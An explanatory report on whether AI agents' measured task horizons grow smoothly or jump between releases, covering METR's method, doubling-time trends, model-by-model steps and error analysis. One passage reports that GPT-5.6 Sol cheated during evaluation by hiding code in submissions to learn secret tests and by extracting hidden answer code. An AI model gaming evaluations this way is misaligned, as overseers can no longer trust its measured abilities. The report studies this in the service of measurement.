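# Smooth growth or jumps between releases in the measured task horizons of AI agents

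## How a task horizon is measured and what would count as a jump

A task horizon measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs for the task. The agent is a language model joined to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and runs it in a loop until it submits an answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. These figures leave open whether successive models lie on one smooth exponential, whether the exponential steepened at some point,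 or whether capability arrives in steps that coincide with particular releases.

Whether horizons grow smoothly or jump matters for safety because many developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities. Smooth growth would let developers and governments anticipate dangerous forms of autonomy, such as the ability to replicate outside human control, and prepare for them. If horizons jump between two releases, the new model may have such abilities before anyone has measured them.

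The standard measure is the 50% horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an expected success rate of 80%. Both are measured in human working time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes clear that neither is the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent could run all night and still have a horizon of minutes if it failed at every task that takes a person longer than that.

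### The tasks and the people who time them

METR's first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and these take people from about a minute to about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and thirty seconds. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the record back to 2019, because early models such as GPT-2 fail at everything longer.

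In one short SWAA task, the person or agent has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password; the right answer is "credentials.txt". A longer task, which takes people 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. At the long end of the range, a RE-Bench task involves a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, have been scrambled. The person or agent has to work out how they were scrambled and repair the network.

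A task counts as long in this sense only if its parts depend on one another. METR's model of a many-hour task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and pays bonuses for success and speed. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the figure. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For tasks without usable timings, METR substitutes an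 expert's estimate. For RE-Bench, the human time is fixed at eight hours, and an agent has to reach the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. All later steps treat human times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines this simplification.

Benchmarks usually grade tasks by difficulty, but METR grades them by how long they take people. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gave two reasons for this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. First, an ordinary benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty, so models soon score close to the maximum and it can no longer track their progress, whereas a single scale of human time can cover both GPT-2 and much later models. Second, models were solving olympiad mathematics that very few people can do while still failing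 at ordinary chores of several steps. Timing only people who already have the relevant expertise removes much of the effect of expertise, so the measure is closer to the number of actions a task requires. Human time also tracked difficulty for machines fairly well in the 2025 data, where its logarithm accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

The task suite has changed twice since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks (TH1.1), and the November 2026 measurements use new, harder tasks (TH2).

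### From passes and failures to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original work and six under the current procedure. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, so partial progress counts as failure. Human reviewers also look at runs flagged for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

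The result for each agent is a cloud of success rates, high for short tasks and low for long ones. METR draws a logistic curve through it, a smooth S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

log odds of success = α − β·log2(t)

where t is the human time of the task. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log odds are their natural logarithm. With t in minutes, α is the agent's log odds on a one-minute task, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. That happens where log2(t) = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

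Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6, which makes α about 4.14. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which corresponds to a success rate of about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the success rate is about 23%. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 24 minutes.

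This is close to what Kwa and colleagues found, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of early 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. An agent with the same two-hour 50% horizon but a β of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 54 minutes, so two agents with equal 50% horizons can differ a good deal in reliability.

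HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks. When fitting the curve, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts as four tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that each model is fitted separately. A new release therefore does not change the horizons of earlier models, as long as the tasks and the method stay the same. METR also chose a logistic curve, and other curves give somewhat different horizons for the strongest models.

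The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The line through the horizons

The second stage is simpler. METR takes the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon, a frontier model being one whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier release, and plots it against the date on which the developer announced the model. Ordinary least squares then gives the best straight line:

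log2(horizon) = a + b·(release date)

A straight line on this scale means that horizons grow exponentially. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 12/b months. Horizons that double every seven months grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and those that double every 3.6 months grow by a factor of about ten.

Release dates are used only at this stage. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the first stage does not use them, and that the exponential trend is therefore an empirical finding. Shuffling the dates among the models would leave every horizon unchanged, but the points would no longer follow a line. The logarithmic scale does not produce a straight line by itself either. If horizons had grown by one hour each year, from one hour to two, three and four, the yearly gains would have been 1, 0.58 and 0.42 doublings, and the trend would have visibly flattened.

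Real models fall above or below the line, and a model's residual is that distance, counted in doublings. If the line predicts 60 minutes and METR measures 120, the residual is +1; a measurement of 30 minutes gives −1. Much of the dispute about jumps is about residuals and whether they are noise.

### Smooth growth, breaks and steps

The simplest description of the record is one exponential with scatter. Growth has a single rate, and the residuals come from measurement error and ordinary differences between models, with no lasting pattern. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate, which bends the trend line but leaves no gap in it. A level shift is a one-off rise or fall of the whole line, after which growth continues at the old rate. From here on, "jump" means a level shift.

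When a single model lands far above the trend line, it takes later models to tell whether the cause was scatter, a level shift or a level shift with a change in slope. Suppose horizons have been doubling every seven months and a new model lands one full doubling above the line. If that was scatter, the next models will fall back around the old line. After a level shift, they will stay about one doubling above it. If the pace has also doubled, they will pull away, gaining a further doubling on the old line every seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, as showing this last pattern, with both a one-off gain and a faster trend.

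The two kinds of break affect forecasts very differently. Growing from a two-hour horizon to 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work, takes about 6.4 doublings, or 45 months at one doubling every seven months. A jump of one doubling shortens that to 38 months, but each later doubling still takes seven months. Halving the doubling time shortens it to 22 months and also halves the time each later doubling takes.

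In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the line on a logarithmic plot curves upwards throughout, with no single break. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, and the formula gives an infinite horizon at that point. METR's trend is interpreted as this kind of "finite-time blowup" in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. Over a few years of data, a gentle upward curve and a line with one bend can look much the same, though they lead to very different forecasts.

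Any record of the best available horizon looks like a staircase, because the horizon can rise only when a developer releases a new model. METR also leaves some releases unmeasured, which merges small steps into larger ones. Smooth growth and a true staircase therefore have to be distinguished by the size of the steps. If growth is a smooth exponential, a model released after a year should add about four times as many doublings as one released after three months. On a true staircase, the size of a step depends on what the release contains, perhaps a larger underlying model or a new training method, and has little to do with the time since the last release.

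A step has to be measured against the time it took. The number of doublings between two models is log2(new horizon ÷ old horizon), and the trend predicts the months elapsed divided by the doubling time. The excess is the actual number of doublings minus the predicted number. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, which is a step of 1.26 doublings. At the older doubling time of seven months, the trend predicts 0.36 doublings, so the excess is 0.9. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, it predicts 0.69, so the excess is about 0.57. A step can also be stated as months of ordinary progress, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* does for a later Anthropic model on a different index. The step to Opus 4.6 equals nearly nine months of progress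 at the older pace and four and a half at the newer.

The same release looks like a large jump against one trend and a moderate one against another, so anyone who reports a jump has to say which trend they assume. They should also fit that trend only to earlier models, because including the new release pulls the line towards it and reduces the measured excess. The excess equals the new model's residual minus the old one's, so if the old model is half a doubling below the line and the new one is half a doubling above it, the excess is one doubling, even though neither model is far from the trend.

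Counting in doublings also assumes that every doubling is an equal improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a change a "big leap" requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that AI capability has no such scale. Nguyen and Fithian note that in METR's data, tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so they judge a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. A real jump in the horizon, measured in human time, can therefore reflect only a small gain in ability, and the risk of confusing the two is greatest for models whose horizons lay between 2 and 30 minutes.

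## The published measurements, release by release

Kwa and colleagues fitted their first trend to models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The leading horizon doubled every seven months, or about ten times over the six years, growing roughly a thousandfold. By the end of that period, the best agents almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours.

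The seven-month doubling time is a rough estimate. Kwa and colleagues were fairly confident only that horizons had been doubling between one and four times a year, or once every 3 to 12 months. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months falls within that range. Errors in the overall level of the horizons matter less for forecasts. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, which is about 3.3 doublings at seven months each, the date at which agents reach any given horizon would move by about two years.

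The 2025 results already contained a hint of faster growth. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend to models from 2024 and 2025 alone, the projected date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the doubling time as seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024. A month later, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days (six months) for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025. The two estimates for 2024 imply very different growth, since horizons grow eightfold a year if they double every four months and fourfold if they double every six. Only a handful of models set a record in any one year, so the slope over a single year depends heavily on which models come first and last.

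Using the larger TH1.1 suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole record and 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. By then, the evidence for the faster pace covered three years of releases instead of one.

### The steps since early 2025

Different pages give different horizons for the same model. METR changed its task suite in January 2026, and on 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The table below uses TH1 figures for releases up to GPT-5, corrected TH1.1 figures from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and a TH2 figure for November 2026. It gives the step between two models only where METR measured both on the same suite.

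The figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which listed them when GPT-5 came out. Cotra gives the horizons of the two Opus models. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary compilation, and are less reliable. The last two columns show how many doublings each trend predicts for the time elapsed.

| Model | Release | Suite | 50% horizon | Months since row above | Step in doublings | Predicted at 7 months | Predicted at 3.6 months |
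|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | TH1 | 59 min | – | – | – | – |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | TH1 | 1 h 32 min | 1.7 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | TH1 | 1 h 50 min | 2.8 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | TH1.1 | about 5 h | 3.6 | new suite | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | TH1.1 | about 5.9 h | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
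| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 1.8 | 1.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | 2.0 | at least 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Longest horizon in the November 2026 update | – | TH2 | 27 h | – | new suite | – | – |

The table is a selection. METR also measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, for instance, between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

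If the two figures were comparable, the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 1.1 doublings in 3.6 months, twice what the seven-month trend predicts and close to what the 3.6-month trend predicts. But the task suite changed between the two measurements, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

### GPT-5 and the jump that did not come

The three gains between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 do not increase with the time between releases. The smallest gain came after the longest wait, before Grok 4, whereas on a perfectly smooth exponential a longer wait would bring a larger gain. But the departures from the trend are small. Starting from Grok 4's horizon of 110 minutes, the seven-month trend predicts 121 minutes for GPT-5 a month later. METR measured 137 minutes, and a 16-minute difference is weak evidence of a jump.

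GPT-5 looks even more ordinary when compared with o3, OpenAI's previous record-holder. Its horizon was 0.57 doublings longer than o3's after 3.7 months, close to the 0.53 predicted by the seven-month trend. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, horizons grew by 1.2 doublings in 164 days, or one every 135 days, which is the pace ryan_greenblatt gives for 2025. So the same release can fit the seven-month trend or a faster one, depending on which earlier model it is compared with.

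Some people had expected much more from 2025, and ryan_greenblatt had found reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, particularly on programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and were getting very large training runs to work. These arguments made a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 conceivable, but GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of it. By then developers had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that none of this had produced a very large jump. This is better evidence for smooth growth than a line fitted afterwards, because the inputs that might have caused such a jump were known and it did not follow.

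The 80% horizon grew even less. According to tdo, GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, up from the previous best of 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4. That is about a third of a doubling since o3, while the seven-month trend predicts half a doubling. One reader replied to the post that the 25 minutes was strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025.

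### From five hours to twelve

Claude Opus 4.6 is the only release in the table that looks like a large step on either trend. Three weeks before its release, Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast for the end of 2026. She noted that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative.

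Part of the surprise came from the order in which METR published its measurements. When Cotra made her forecast, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR didn't add its horizon of about 5.9 hours to the record until 4 February, the day before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Including GPT-5.2 splits the rise from 5 to 12 hours into two steps, of about a quarter of a doubling and one doubling.

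The larger of the two is still very unusual. Starting from GPT-5.2's horizon, the seven-month trend predicts about 7.1 hours for a model released eight weeks later, and the 3.6-month trend predicts about 8.4 hours. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is about three quarters of a doubling above the first prediction and half a doubling above the second. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is below the estimate for GPT-5.2, so the data are compatible with no step between the two models.

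The release stands out less over a longer span. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of about four minutes. From there, the horizon doubled every 5.2 months on average up to Opus 4.5, and every 4.6 months up to Opus 4.6. A single release can shorten the average doubling time over three years by more than half a month, even when its own horizon is this uncertain.

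### Models that METR missed or could not measure

METR does not promise to measure the horizon of every leading model at its release date, which anyone looking for jumps would want. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A measurement involves about a thousand runs, which in theory take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. With limited capacity, METR prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes picks a model out of curiosity.

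The delay between a model's release and its measurement varies. METR's log lists o3 on the day of its release, Opus 4.6 about two weeks after release, GPT-5.2 nearly eight weeks after, and Gemini 3 Pro eleven weeks after. A late measurement doesn't distort the fitted trend, which uses release dates, but it can make the next model look like a bigger advance than it was, as happened with Opus 4.6.

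Models that METR never measures leave a more lasting gap. The TH1.1 record has no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It also has gaps in the early years, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The earliest points in any trend that goes back to 2019 therefore have to come from TH1.

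In 2026 a lack of long tasks became the main obstacle to measuring horizons. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Even the enlarged suite has none longer than 30 hours. An agent that passes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its horizon. On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

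The notice came with the last new point on that chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. METR measured an early version of the model and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. The point is hard to use because this figure is only a lower bound and the tested version is not the one that Anthropic launched. The step since Opus 4.6 was at least 0.42 doublings. The 3.6-month trend predicts 0.56, or a horizon of about 17.6 hours, so the model could be well above the trend or slightly below it. If further training improved the model before launch, the step to the launched version was larger by an unknown amount.

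METR then tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release in the summer of 2026. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reported that the horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, meaning reward hacking or any strategy that a task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold, though it believes the scaffold's prompts can also affect the rate.

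If METR counted cheating as success, a model that exploits its tests more often would appear to have a longer horizon. If METR counts cheating as failure, the measured horizon may be too short, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Either choice could create a jump between two releases of equal ability or hide a real one.

By September METR was no longer relying on the suite to test a new leading model. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) reports that METR had ten working days of access to the model and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning with a collection of rated conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The five tasks can inform that judgment,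 but they don't provide a measurement of the model's task horizon.

METR publishes a horizon only once it has an estimate it considers reliable, so the models most likely to be missing are those at the top of the range or those whose results are hardest to interpret. METR added no new points to the chart from May to November 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic released several stronger models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out on 3 September, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If there was a jump between two releases in those months, the TH1.1 record would not show it.

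### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues resumed publishing measurements on 20 November 2026 with TH2, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

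Press accounts describe the top result more generously. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The top result, 27 hours, is about three and a half working days. Reaching a 40-hour week would take more than half a doubling, or two months of growth at the new pace.

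A doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as the original seven months, but only modestly faster than more recent estimates. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both give the earlier pace as a doubling about every four months, close to the 4.3 months that METR had found for models since 2023. The new figure mostly confirms a faster pace that was already visible in January, and adds little evidence of a new break in 2026.

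The growth implied by the 27-hour figure depends on which earlier model is the starting point. If the figure belongs to a model released in early September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, growth since Opus 4.5 looks fast, because starting from that model's five hours, the 3.6-month trend predicts about 30 hours by then and the seven-month trend only about 13. Growth since Opus 4.6 looks slow, because starting from its 12 hours, the 3.6-month trend predicts about 45 hours and the seven-month trend about 24. Opus 4.6 may have been above the fast trend by chance, with later models returning to it. Alternatively, the same agent may score lower on TH2 than on TH1.1, in which case the apparent slowdown comes from the tasks.

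The choice of suite matters less over a longer span. The rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to 27 hours is 4.8 doublings, an average of one every 3.8 months over the 18 months to September 2026. If the change of suites had shifted the 27-hour figure by half in either direction, the average would still be between about 3.4 and 4.4 months. The record is therefore much stronger evidence for fast growth since early 2025 than for any particular step along the way. Cotra's January forecast also looks more accurate over this span. Her median was 24 hours by the end of 2026, which she thought much too conservative by March but which is close to what METR found in November.

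TH2 extends the range of the measurements but makes them less certain. According to Faisal, the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had to substitute an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1. Timing people on work that lasts several days is expensive, but without it, a horizon of 27 hours depends on how accurate the experts' estimates are.

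### Tasks that need judgment

METR also added tasks whose results no program can score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff graded the proposals and found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found improvement on work of this kind. METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The two grades could reflect either steady improvement or a sudden advance in a single release, and grades can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports.

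The gap matters because the growth in horizons may partly reflect what developers can train for. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Horizons could therefore grow quickly on checkable tasks and more slowly on others. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

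Ramez Naam, an author and investor, tried to quantify this difference using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that the 80% horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives about 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. These are differences in level at a single date, and horizons on everyday work could be much shorter than METR's and still double just as fast.

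## How much error a single measurement carries

The rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is the best published candidate for a jump, but METR's staff warn against taking it literally. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact. A step between two models is evidence of a jump only if it exceeds the trend by more than the errors in the two measurements could explain.

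### How METR calculates its intervals

METR estimates the error with a bootstrap, a method that resamples the existing data many times to see how much the result varies. The program draws 79 task families at random from the 79 in the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families come up two or three times and on average 37% don't come up at all. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. It then recalculates the weights and fits a new curve, which gives a new horizon. METR repeats this thousands of times and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the horizons. The range of the remaining horizons is the 95% confidence interval.

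In a note on the measure's limitations that METR published, Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, wrote that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. METR's estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For earlier models, the interval had typically run from about half the estimate to about double it.

Most of this width comes from the choice of tasks rather than luck in individual attempts. If attempts were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts on about 60% of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it does so on 83%. A model that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so running it six more times adds little information compared with a new task. The intervals mainly show how different a horizon could have been if METR had written other tasks of the same kind. METR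 points out that they overstate how much the horizon would vary if the same model were run on the same tasks again.

The bootstrap does not account for error in the human time assigned to each task, for the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong model, or for how the result depends on the scaffold and on METR's decisions about cheating.

### Testing the step to Claude Opus 4.6

The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. That is 13 months of growth at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, and more than two years at the older doubling time of seven months. The interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate of 12 hours and 2.5 above it.

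The upper end is so high because the suite has few tasks that Opus 4.6 fails. Cotra counted 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. Some of the bootstrap's random draws leave out most of the tasks Opus 4.6 fails, so almost no failures remain to lower the fitted curve at the long end. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours, which is nearly a whole doubling down or about half a doubling up. Before Opus 4.6, *How to game the METR plot* noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably.

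The step from Opus 4.5 was 1.26 doublings, against the 0.69 and 0.36 that the fast and slow trends predict. To see whether error could account for the difference, the two intervals have to be combined. The true step is smaller than the measured one if METR overestimated Opus 4.6 or underestimated Opus 4.5. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends 1.18 doublings downwards, and the one that METR gave for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 extends 1.19 upwards. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the step is

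√(1.18² + 1.19²) ≈ 1.67 doublings

The true step could therefore be as low as −0.4 doublings, which would make Opus 4.6 the weaker model. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.9. That range includes no progress, both trends, and a jump far larger than anyone has suggested.

The same calculation gives a rough threshold for the rest of the record. If each horizon has an independent error of up to one doubling in either direction, the margin for a step between two models is √2, or about 1.4, doublings. A new model's horizon would therefore have to be about 2.7 times as long as the trend predicts before measurement error became an unlikely explanation. No step in the published record exceeds the trend by that much. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 exceeds even the slow seven-month trend by only 0.9 doublings.

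Much of that excess comes from four tasks. METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks it has made public, in case developers had trained on them. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

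If the horizon of Opus 4.5 stays near five hours without the public tasks, the step to Opus 4.6 shrinks to about half a doubling, which lies between the predictions of the two trends. The four successes still seem genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at tasks like these, which involve optimising a program or a model. The new model may well have jumped ahead at optimisation, but there is much less evidence for a similar jump on long tasks in general, which the horizon is meant to measure.

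### When two models fail the same tasks

Assuming that the errors are independent somewhat overstates the error in a comparison between two models because, as Kwa points out, the performance of different models is correlated. If METR happened to write unusually easy three-hour tasks, for example, the measured horizons of both Opus models would be too long, but the step between them would change little.

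The strength of this effect depends on the correlation between the two errors, ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The margin for the step becomes

√(a² + b² − 2ρab)

where a and b are the margins of the two horizons. With the figures for the Opus models, a correlation above about 0.43 would be enough to rule out a step of zero. Ruling out the seven-month trend would take a correlation above 0.71, and ruling out the 3.6-month trend would take one above 0.88. So it is quite plausible that Opus 4.6 really is better than Opus 4.5, and possible that it beat the old trend. Showing that it beat the recent trend would require the two errors to be almost identical.

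METR's published intervals can't settle whether the two models' horizons differ, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A direct test would draw the same tasks for both models in every repetition and record the difference between their horizons. Tasks that both models always pass or always fail would have little effect on the result. But the result would still depend on which tasks METR included that only one of the models can solve, and for the Opus models these are largely the four RE-Bench tasks.

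Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models' horizons differ. If each horizon has a margin of one doubling either way, the intervals overlap until the horizons are two doublings apart, but a gap of 1.4 doublings is enough to tell them apart when the errors are independent, and a smaller gap is enough when the errors are correlated. Critics use this test to argue that the suite can't even separate models whose abilities plainly differ. Their example is GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, whose intervals overlap substantially although most users found the later model much better.

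The suite can separate models released several months apart. In METR's January 2026 figures, the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and the interval for GPT-5, released less than six months later, runs from 117 to 480 minutes. Measurement error is a fair complaint about comparisons between consecutive releases, which are often only weeks apart, and a jump would have to show up in those comparisons.

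### Errors in the human times

Each task's position on the scale depends on timings from a handful of people. Nguyen and Fithian say that about four people typically attempt a task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin counts 286 successful timings for 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, or about three each.

METR found that about 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length. Under METR's model of the scatter, the mean of four successful timings would be within a factor of about 1.6 about 80% of the time. Experts' estimates are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four. These estimates matter most for the strongest models, because METR had valid human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more.

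If the errors in the human times are random, they largely cancel out across the suite. ErnestScribbler tested this in a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, which carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the trend. The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%, which is small compared with the width already caused by the choice of tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

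An error that affects all tasks alike distorts the horizons themselves much more. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, about the size of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But the error would move both models' horizons by the same factor, so the step between them would not change.

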